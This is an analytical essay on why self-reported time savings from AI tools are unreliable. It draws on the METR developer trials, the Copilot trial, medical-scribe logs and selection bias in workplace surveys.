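When AI saves little time, a worker who misjudges how long a task would have taken without it can make a much larger error in the saving she reports. Suppose a report takes 54 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 without it, a saving of 10%. A worker who remembers the 54 minutes correctly but thinks the report would have taken 72 minutes without AI will report a saving of 25%. She overestimated the time without AI by a fifth, but her reported saving is two and a half times the true figure. If she had guessed 50 minutes, she would have reported that AI slowed her down. The same mistakes matter much less when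 the saving is large. If AI had cut the hour to 12 minutes, a guess of 72 would have raised her reported saving only from 80% to 83%.

### Remembering the time with AI

Workers can easily forget some of the time they spend using AI, especially the time spent checking its output. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*. One said that building a data workflow would take him three to four days, but that with AI he can get "the code and steps in 15–30 minutes". These two times probably cover different amounts of work, because after half an hour he still needs to test the code. Participants also described rewriting prompts for the same task and correcting the output. The researchers concluded that organisations often overlook this work when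 they judge performance.

AI agents make it even harder to remember how long a task took. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that some programmers in an experiment begun in August 2025 struggled to record their hours because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a programmer spends five minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for 40 minutes, she could say the task took five minutes or 45.

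Some of the time AI appears to save is spent later, or by a colleague who finds the mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) contrasts a "stopwatch" view, which counts only the minutes spent on the task, with a "ledger" that includes this later time. It models a worker who checks AI output and takes κ minutes, on average, to find an error when there is one. If she believes the AI makes *m* times fewer errors than it really does, she stops checking too early and loses a net κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes. With κ at 10 minutes and *m* at 3, she saves 11 minutes of checking but loses 20 to the extra errors she lets through, a net loss of nine. She could still honestly report being 11 minutes faster, because the stopwatch view leaves out the later loss. The paper's one experiment tested an AI reviewer, not people, so it gives no estimate of how much time office workers lose this way.

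### Imagining the time without AI

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a text, that each take a person less than five minutes. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with a chatbot. Others did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot, while the researchers timed them.

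| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants predicted quite accurately how long they would take without AI, but with AI they took twice as long as they expected. People who used the chatbot spent 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds on the response. On the easier version of each task, AI made them 10 seconds slower, even though 41% of all prompts were pasted from the instructions.

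These tasks exaggerate the problem because a minute of prompting is a large part of a two-minute task but a tiny part of a two-day one. The participants were also predicting rather than remembering, but experience did not correct the error when Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either alone or with AI. Those who had used AI were afterwards more convinced that it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone.

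People may keep overestimating the time AI saves even after using it, because it makes work feel easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 1,237 people. It found no overall difference in completion time with and without AI, but people who used AI rated the work as less effortful, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that this ease may contribute to the overestimates, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the people who overestimated had not done the tasks. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added almost two because the chatbot's long answers were hard to follow.

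Regular use of AI can also change how people imagine working without it. One IT professional in Abou Khamis's study said that going back to manual research felt bad because it takes him a full day instead of 15 to 30 minutes. If he now finds the manual work frustrating, he may imagine it as slower than it was. He may also have become slower at it through lack of practice, in which case AI saves him more time than it would save a colleague who had never used AI.

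### METR's early-2025 trial

The strongest evidence that professionals misjudge AI's effect on their own work is the trial of programmers in Lobentanzer's review. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers listed 246 tasks, mostly bugs and new features, that took two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

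| Estimate of AI's effect on completion time | Change |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 39% less time |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less time |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less time |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less time |
| Measured | 19% more time (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

Doing the work changed the developers' estimate by only four percentage points. For a task that would have taken an hour without AI, the measured effect implies about 71 minutes with AI, while their own estimate implies 48. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, but never the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison.

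They had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also recorded how long each task took after finishing it, and the measured result depends on those records. But they misjudged the difference AI made. To believe that AI had saved them 20% on a task that took 71 minutes, they would have to think it would have taken 89 minutes alone.

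The researchers reviewed 84 hours of usable screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most developers reported making major changes to its code.

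Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. The researchers call this analysis speculative, because 16 people are too few to compare subgroups reliably. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and the researchers could not tell whether those developers had traded speed for ease, as Yu's participants may have done.

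The slowdown may not apply in other settings. Becker and colleagues expected that AI could help much more on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models could speed up even these developers. The interval for the slowdown also starts at 2%, so the true effect may have been slight. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down, because even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

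In February 2026, METR wrote that developers were probably more sped up by AI than in early 2025, though its later experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much. The 19% figure measured one group using tools that are now well behind the best, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how AI affects programmers today.

### The GitHub Copilot trial

An earlier trial apparently found the opposite error. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers, gave 45 of them Copilot at random, and asked all of them to write a simple web server, with higher pay for faster work. Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. They took an average of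 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a time saving of 55.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

After a trial of Copilot, its users estimated an average gain of 35%, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate. But they compare a 35% "increase in productivity" with a 55.8% cut in time, which are different measures. A 55.8% cut in time means that users worked 2.26 times as fast, a productivity gain of 126%, while a 35% productivity gain saves only 26% of the time. If the users meant productivity, they underestimated by even more than the paper reports. However, the confidence interval for the measured time saving includes both 26% and 35%, so the trial doesn't show conclusively that they were wrong.

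The control group also answered 35%, although they had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot. Using the tool for an hour or so evidently didn't change the average estimate people had formed from the video. It did raise the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release, which was about $27 among those who had used it and $17 in the control group. This question and Microsoft's question about free lunches both measure whether people like a tool.

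The job advertisement may explain why users underestimated how long the task would take without Copilot. Applicants had read there to expect at most about an hour's work, so someone who finished in 71 minutes with Copilot had little reason to suspect that people without it were taking more than two and a half hours. A user who thought Copilot had saved her 35% of the time was assuming the task would have taken about 109 minutes without it.

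These studies suggest when people are likely to err in each direction.

| Study | Average estimate by participants | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| METR, after the trial | 20% less time | 19% more time |
| Yu and colleagues, before simple tasks | 56% less time | 8% less time |
| GitHub Copilot, after the task | 26% or 35% less time | 56% less time |

People may judge the time AI saves them mostly from a general belief that it saves a lot, and adjust too little for the task in front of them. This would explain why, across the three studies, they overestimate the savings on familiar work and on tasks so short that writing the prompt takes longer than doing the task, but underestimate them on a standard task that the AI can nearly do by itself. The explanation is tentative because the studies are quite different and the only underestimate dates from 2022, when few programmers had used such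 a tool. Underestimates could become common again if agents do weeks of work in an afternoon, since few people can say how long they would have needed for a project they would never have tried without AI.

Some evidence suggests that people judge their work with AI quite well. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that programmers' ratings of their own performance and effort matched their measured performance about as well with AI as without it, and concluded that the gap in METR's trial is not general. The two results are compatible. METR's developers could also tell a long task from a short one, but a programmer who knows that today's session went better than yesterday's may still not know how it would have gone without AI.

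### Pressure and question wording

People may also give an answer they don't believe. A worker whose manager has paid for an AI tool and promoted it has reasons to say that it helps. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down. Workers could also understate the time they save, for fear that their manager will fill it with more work or ask whether the team needs all its staff. An anonymous survey reduces both worries, but a survey run by the employer may not feel anonymous.

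The wording of a question can push answers up without any dishonesty, as in Microsoft's survey of its salespeople. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) used a more neutral question, asking 204 software professionals in 38 countries roughly how long they now spend on an activity that used to take eight hours without AI. The researchers do the subtraction, and respondents estimate the time with AI, which they have at least experienced.

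For work that used to take eight hours, the only answers that showed a saving were two, four or six hours, so the smallest saving in the results is 25%. A programmer who now needs seven hours has no accurate answer to give. If she chooses six, her recorded saving doubles from 12.5% to 25%, and if enough people do the same, a tool that saves everyone an eighth of their time will seem to save them a quarter. The question also covers only activities for which the respondent already uses AI, and few people keep using it where it doesn't help. Giray and colleagues add that most respondents' organisations have no objective measure of productivity, so they had nothing to check their answers against.

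When surveys allow small or negative answers, some people give them. In the Korean survey described earlier, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found that people who had used AI in the previous week cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change, and a small group said AI had made their work take longer. Microsoft's time bands did not include an option for people whose work took longer.

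### Comparing answers with work records

A few studies have compared what workers say about AI with what software recorded while they worked. The best of these are about doctors, because electronic medical records log how many minutes doctors spend writing notes.

Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii who tried Abridge, an AI scribe, for three months from December 2024. Before the trial, 25 of them said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours. By the end, only six did. According to the paper, most clinicians reported saving hours a week. In the logs of the 45 heaviest users, time spent on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, or 68 minutes over five days. Their logged work outside normal hours, which is closer to what the survey asked about, fell by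 only 3.6 minutes a day, a change that could be due to chance.

The survey covered every participant and the logs only the heavy users, so the comparison is imperfect. But heavy users should have saved more time than the rest, so including everyone in the logs would probably have widened the gap. A better objection is that the record system counts weekday charting as out-of-hours work only before 7 a.m. and after 5.30 p.m., while a doctor may also count the half hour between her last patient and 5.30. The survey was also not anonymous, because the researchers had to match each person's answers from before and after.

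The doctors' average rating of how rushed they felt fell by 58%, and their rating of the mental demand of writing notes fell by 46%, while the logged time on notes fell by 21%. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe may work mainly by reducing doctors' mental load, which leads them to report more time saved than was logged. This resembles Yu's finding about effort, though here the tool also saved some time.

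Lobentanzer describes a larger study of 252 physicians, of whom 86.5% thought an AI scribe had cut their documentation time. In the logs, each 10-point rise in the percentage of visits where a doctor used the scribe went with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour, a modest benefit. But the doctors who felt they had saved time were no more likely than the others to have saved any (the odds ratio was 0.975, where 1 means no relationship). Asking doctors whether they had saved time would therefore not help a hospital give its licences to those who gain most.

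Studies of programmers are harder to interpret because the records count what people produce, not how long they take. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) reports that Stray and colleagues examined 703 code repositories over two years and found no statistically significant rise in activity after AI tools became available, although the developers said they felt more productive. The developers may have done the same amount of work in less time or with less frustration, which counts of code changes would not show. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, also warns that before-and-after comparisons can pick up seasonal changes in workload.

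In *Evolving with AI* (2026), the survey answers agree with logs from coding software. Of the programmers surveyed, 82.3% said AI tools had made them more productive, and the logs showed the number of characters typed rising by 587 a month among AI users, compared with 75 among non-users. The logs are weak confirmation, because more typing does not necessarily mean a better program, and people who took up AI may have been on busier projects anyway. Together, the medical studies are stronger evidence, because their logs measure the same thing that the doctors estimated.

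### Speed and value

A worker can also report her speed correctly and still give a misleading impression of her productivity, because AI changes which tasks people do. A METR note on defining productivity gains (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, and takes an hour to finish one of either. AI then halves the time she needs for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still divides her day evenly, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each.

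With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up factor of 1.33. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a factor of 1.5. Both are correct, and the gain in the value of her work lies between them, depending on how useful the four extra pull requests are. As an illustration, METR supposes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so many of one are worth little without the other. Her output then rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

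The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks and not at others.

| Measure of the gain | Pull request falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of the work | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

An estimate of how long last week's work would have taken without AI includes tasks that people did only because AI made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In one of METR's examples, a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI did nothing to speed up the rest of the work, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9), though the website may hardly matter to the project. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats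 its estimates of how long engineers would need to reproduce AI-assisted code as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something else.

METR applies the argument to Anthropic's estimate of an 80% time saving. Anthropic combined that figure with an estimate that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and concluded that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high. People may give Claude a paragraph it can translate in seconds and do the rest of the translation themselves, so an 80% saving on the requests Claude receives may not apply to translation work as a whole.

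METR's ordering of the three measures depends on people dividing their time sensibly, which requires accurate beliefs about where AI helps. People who overestimate how much it helps, as the developers did in early 2025, may move their effort to tasks that AI does not speed up. METR acknowledges that the order could then reverse.

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. They included software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and about half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median answer on speed was 3, meaning that the same work would have taken three times as long without AI. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. A vendor that published only the speed result could advertise a 200% gain, even though the median gains in value were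 between 40% and 100%.

The value questions were supposed to measure nearly the same thing. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked for a fraction of the value, which should have been roughly the reciprocal of the number of months, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered one half. The answers differed noticeably from this. METR had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because dividing work between people wastes some effort, but did not clearly find that. Respondents probably did not have a number in mind and made one up to suit each question.

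The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents were recalling the first figure and forecasting the last, so the rise may partly reflect a belief that AI keeps improving. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. That seems consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence, in part because METR had to estimate the salaries and because employees don't receive most of the value of their work.

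METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR suggests that its staff may know from the early-2025 trial how easily people overestimate AI's benefits and correct for it, that they may correct too much, or that they may do work that AI helps less. It leans slightly towards the first explanation. If either of the first two is right, what staff had read about AI's effects changed what they reported about their own work, which would be further evidence that expectations shape these answers.

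Extreme answers need particular care because they can make up most of the time savings a survey reports. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week. These workers account for more than half of all reported hours saved. If they overstate their savings by half, the national total is much too high even if everyone else answers accurately.

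METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a value gain of at least 10 on two or more questions. Two of them had public results from their work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others gave descriptions that did not match METR's sense of what agents could do. One person did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. Before analysing the data, it had removed 10 of 359 responses that contained several contradictions or impossible answers, but this left in implausible answers from people who were consistent.

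For future surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who do the work. Managers see what a team delivers and have less reason to confuse an easier day with a more productive one. But they see less of the prompting and correcting that Abou Khamis and colleagues describe, and know even less than the workers do about how long a task would have taken without AI.

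## Who is asked and who answers

A survey can greatly overstate the gain from AI even if every respondent reports her time savings accurately, because the people who answer rarely represent the people the result is supposed to describe. Staff drop out of the sample at several points between a company's payroll and the returned questionnaires, and those who gain least from AI often drop out first.

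Suppose a company with 4,000 staff buys 1,000 licences for an AI assistant. The 200 keenest licence holders each save 60 minutes a week, and the other 800 each save 10. Half of those 800 use the assistant less than once a week. The 3,000 people without a licence save nothing. The vendor surveys everyone who uses the assistant at least weekly. Half of the keenest users reply, but only a tenth of the others it surveys do.

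| Group | People | Average saving per week |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 4,000 | 5 minutes |
| Licence holders | 1,000 | 20 minutes |
| Licence holders who use the assistant weekly | 600 | 27 minutes |
| Weekly users who reply | 140 | 46 minutes |

The vendor would report 46 minutes, about nine times the average for all staff, although nobody exaggerated. That figure describes only the 140 people who replied. A manager deciding whether to renew the 1,000 licences needs the 20-minute average, and one who wants to know what regular users gain needs the 27-minute average. The effect on the whole company is the five-minute average for all staff.

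Some of these steps can also lower the average. If managers hand out licences by rank, the holders may gain less than their juniors would have. People who are angry about a tool sometimes reply to complain, and the heaviest users may be too busy to reply. More often, though, people keep using a tool because it helps them, and those people are more willing to answer questions about it. A vendor that samples its own customer list also misses the companies that tried the product and cancelled.

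### The chance of replying

Non-response bias is the difference between the average among people who reply and the average among everyone invited. If *p* is a person's chance of replying and *y* is the gain she would report, then

bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) ÷ (average of *p*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is the average of the product *py* minus the product of the averages of *p* and *y*. It is positive when people with larger gains are more likely to reply, and zero when the chance of replying has no linear relationship with the gain. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit this formula to the statistician Bethlehem.

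Suppose the vendor now invites all 1,000 licence holders, whose true average is 20 minutes. Half of the 200 keenest reply and a tenth of the other 800, which makes 100 replies of 60 minutes and 80 replies of 10. The survey reports 6,800 ÷ 180, or about 38 minutes. To get the same result from the formula:

- The average chance of replying is 180 ÷ 1,000, or 0.18.
- The average of *p* times *y* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10, or 6.8.
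- The covariance is 6.8 − 0.18 × 20, or 3.2.
- The bias is 3.2 ÷ 0.18, or about 18 minutes, which added to the true 20 gives 38.

If the two groups' chances of replying were 5% and 1% instead of 50% and 10%, the response rate would fall from 18% to 1.8%, but the survey would still report 38 minutes, because one group would still be five times as likely to reply as the other. The covariance and the average chance of replying would both shrink tenfold, so their ratio would stay the same.

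A low response rate does not prove that a result is wrong. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias. It also describes an experiment in which the Pew Research Center ran the same survey twice, with response rates of 25% and 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons.

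A high response rate limits the bias from who chooses to reply. If the 200 keenest of 1,000 licence holders save 60 minutes each and the rest save 10, the true average is 20 minutes. With 800 replies, the survey average cannot exceed 22.5 minutes, even if all 200 of the keenest are among them. With 180 replies, it could in principle be anything from 10 to 60 minutes.

Nonresponse bias is most likely to be large when what a survey measures also affects who answers it. In the National Research Council's example, people who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates usually contain too many volunteers. This difference exists within age and other demographic groups, so weighting the answers to match the population can't remove the bias. In much the same way, a survey about AI probably attracts people who like AI, whatever their age or job.

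A vendor could correct for some of this, because it has records of how much each licence holder uses the product. In the example, if it knew that the keenest users were 20% of licence holders, it could give their average a weight of 20% and get back to 20 minutes. This works only if the light users who reply gain as much as the light users who don't. Flygare and Hedlin point out that the covariance is hard to estimate because the non-respondents' answers are missing. Researchers can get some of those answers by following up a random sample of non-respondents, but the National Research Council notes that such follow-ups are expensive and need a high response rate themselves.

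Readers can at least check how many people a survey invited. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* states that 602 of roughly 2,500 finance executives answered its survey on AI in the last quarter of 2025, a response rate of 24%. It adds that 2,500 is probably too high because some of the executives may have changed jobs, so the real rate was probably higher. Vendors' headlines usually give only the number of replies. More replies reduce the error due to chance but not the bias, so ten times as many licence holders replying at the same rates would still report 38 minutes.

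### Questions put only to users

Researchers without a product to sell also leave non-users out, often because people who don't use a tool can't describe its effects. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write computer programs, mostly at American universities. Those who had never tried AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, were asked why and then left the survey. The others rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "I am more productive when using this tool", from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9.

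O'Brien and colleagues write that the average is probably too high because only people who used AI rated the statements. Of the 210 people who explained why they did not use AI, 41 said that it saved them no time or slowed them down. One had wasted hours on a fault caused by a function ChatGPT had made up.

The missing answers would probably not have changed the result much. The average of 3.9 comes from 623 people. It would have fallen to about 3.7 if the 41 had all given the lowest possible score, or if all 210 had chosen the midpoint. Most of the scientists who used AI thought it made them more productive.

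The scientists who never opened the survey are a larger unknown. O'Brien and colleagues advertised it through professional networks, newsletters and a University of Michigan mailing list of 18,851 addresses. They can't calculate a response rate because recipients could forward the link, but with only 1,272 responses, fewer than 7% of the people invited can have responded. The respondents were also fairly junior, and 331 of the 868 were student research assistants. Less experienced programmers used AI more and rated its effect on their productivity higher, although both relationships were weak. A sample of senior scientists would probably have given a somewhat lower average.

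Surveys can miss people who have given up on AI even when nobody deliberately excludes them, because people who volunteer for a study of AI tools usually have some interest in them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, recruited through its researchers' own contacts and Facebook groups for developers. It acknowledges that people who had abandoned AI tools or never adopted them were "underrepresented or absent".

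A survey that pops up inside a product misses people who have not adopted it and over-represents its most active users, who are more likely to be there when the invitation appears. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), which is not about AI, describes both problems in one such survey, which had a response rate of about 0.6%. If an AI assistant displayed an invitation for a single day, everyone who opened it daily would see it, but only about one in 30 of those who opened it once a month would.

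The largest recent survey of public servants, reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), covered 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. It avoids part of the problem by asking everyone who had ever used generative AI about its effects, including people who had stopped. Of these current and former users, 79% said it had improved their productivity.

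That 79% still excludes the 32% of respondents who had never used generative AI. If they gained nothing, 54% of all respondents gained. Both percentages are correct, but a government that expects gains across its whole workforce needs the lower one.

Even 54% may be too high for public servants in general. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay, and they warn that public servants on the site may be more interested in technology than their colleagues. They did not weight the answers to match each country's public workforce. The survey dates from March 2025, 20 months before publication, so it covers older tools.

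Among users, 85% of supervisors reported a gain, compared with 75% of other staff. Supervisors were also more likely to have used generative AI (77%, compared with 62%). Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives about 65% of all supervisors and 47% of all other staff, so counting non-users widens the gap from 10 percentage points to about 19. Supervisors were more common in the South African sample, where users were most positive, but Esnaashari and colleagues report that regressions that included location and demographic characteristics support their comparisons. They suggest that supervisors do more drafting, summarising and reporting, where gains are easiest to see.

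### Executives and their staff

The difference between bosses and workers is much larger in a survey by Section, a company that sells AI training and consulting to employers. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (January 2026) covers 5,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The survey ran from late September to early November 2025 and included only people at companies with at least 1,000 employees, according to eMarketer's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026). The comparison between executives and non-managers comes from Landymore's *Workers Say AI Is Useless*, which took it from the *Wall Street Journal*.

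| Time AI saves per week | Executives | Non-managers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40% | 24% |
| More than 12 hours | 19% | 2% | 6% |

*The AI Efficiency Puzzle* reports that nearly 80% of top executives said they saved at least four hours a week and more than 40% said they saved more than eight, while only a little over 30% of employees said they saved more than two. The typical executive therefore reported saving between four and eight hours a week, and the typical employee less than two.

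Each respondent stated how much time AI saved her, so an executive who saves 12 hours and an analyst who saves none may both be right. These answers don't support Landymore's headline, which calls the bosses "oblivious". Section's *85% of workers don't use AI for business value* reports that 80% of executives had access to AI tools, compared with 32% of individual contributors, its term for staff who manage nobody. For AI training the figures were 81% and 27%. Many of the 40% who saved no time may have had no AI tool.

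Section's press release, *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren't Using AI to Drive Business Value*, uses these figures to describe individual contributors as "48% less likely to have access to AI tools". The difference between 80% and 32% is 48 percentage points, which makes them 60% less likely, so this time the error understates the gap.

BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), which compares only regular users of AI, found a much narrower gap between bosses and staff. In that survey, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. BCG's "frontline" employees are office workers who manage nobody, like Section's individual contributors. This suggests that much of Section's gap comes from who has the tools and uses them, though a substantial gap remains between BCG's leaders and their staff.

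The two surveys differ even more in the overall level. In BCG's, 52% of regular users saved at least eight hours a week, while in Section's, 14% of all respondents did. BCG's regular users numbered 8,989 out of 11,749 workers surveyed in 14 countries and regions (BCG 2026). If none of the other workers saved eight hours, the share for the full sample was about 40%, so counting only regular users explains about 12 of the 38 percentage points between the surveys. BCG's survey was published about seven months after Section's ended and covered more countries, which may account for some of the rest. But in Lazer and colleagues' American survey, from the same summer as BCG's report, the share saving at least eight hours was 9%.

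Executives' reported use of AI also differs greatly between surveys. In Section's, 57% of top executives used AI for work every day and only 2% never did. *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* (Zillman, 2026) reports that in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 28% of executives never used AI at work and only 7% used it for more than five hours a week. Saving 12 hours with five hours of use means doing 17 hours' work in five, a time saving of 71%. Some executives may manage that, but it is hard to believe Section's finding that 19% save more than 12 hours a week if so few use AI for even five. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of executive, and some of Section's may have overestimated their savings.

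In the surveys that Zillman describes, American executives used AI for 1.7 hours a week and employees for 1.8. But executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% over three years, while employees expected 0.9%. The 3,000 employees did not necessarily work for the same firms as the executives, so the surveys don't compare bosses with their own staff.

Nicholas Bloom, an economist at Stanford University who worked on the surveys, offers two interpretations. Employees may know best because they do the work, and their bosses may have believed the hype. Or employees may not see the full picture, because a boss can close or reorganise a whole division, which matters more than making one task faster. Bloom leans towards the second.

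The job forecasts give his view some support. American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2%, while employees expected a rise of about 0.5%. Adding each group's productivity and employment forecasts gives a rough forecast of output growth, 1.1% for executives and 1.4% for employees. On this calculation, the two groups expect similar growth in output and disagree mainly about how many people will produce it. This assumes that both groups understood productivity as output per worker, and some employees may have been thinking of their own speed.

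Executives and staff do contradict each other when the question is about the company instead of the respondent. In the June edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), 57% of top executives said AI was widely integrated into their company's workflows, compared with 18% of individual contributors. Staff see how their own team works, while executives hear about every team, often from people who want to report progress. Neither group is a good source for the average across a company. Section also has an interest in the results, since it sells the training that it says workers lack. The rise it reports in weekly AI use, from 55% to 67%, comes from comparing a survey of three countries with one of the United States alone.

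### When the people who gain most stay away

Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. The clearest case is the experiment METR began in August 2025 to follow up its early-2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. As before, the developers chose which tasks to submit, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

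| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative change means tasks took less time, so the returning developers worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI and the new ones about 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero. They also overlap widely, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The new developers included some who worked on smaller and newer projects, where METR had expected AI to help more, yet the group's estimated time saving was smaller.

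METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take him 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

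A developer who holds back these tasks lowers the measured effect of AI. Suppose she has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time for seven of them by 5% and for the other three by 60%, an average saving of 21.5%. If she submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 5%. The formula for non-response bias applies here too, with a task's chance of entering the experiment in place of a person's chance of replying. The covariance is now negative because the tasks with the largest savings are the least likely to enter, and the bias is −16.5 percentage points.

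Random assignment made the tasks done with AI similar to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers had submitted. The result can therefore be a fair estimate for those tasks and still be too low for the developers' work as a whole.

Randomisation may also have failed for some of the tasks that did enter the study. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned tasks that were going slowly without AI, the average time for the remaining ones would be too low, and AI would seem to save less time. Developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. This could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on which condition produced better work.

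For these reasons METR calls the estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, which biases the estimates downward as long as they can tell roughly which tasks AI helps with more than others. Developers in the first trial expected AI to help when it slowed them down, but developers can rank tasks correctly and still overestimate the saving on every one. METR adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, though they include the most active users of AI, who may be of most interest.

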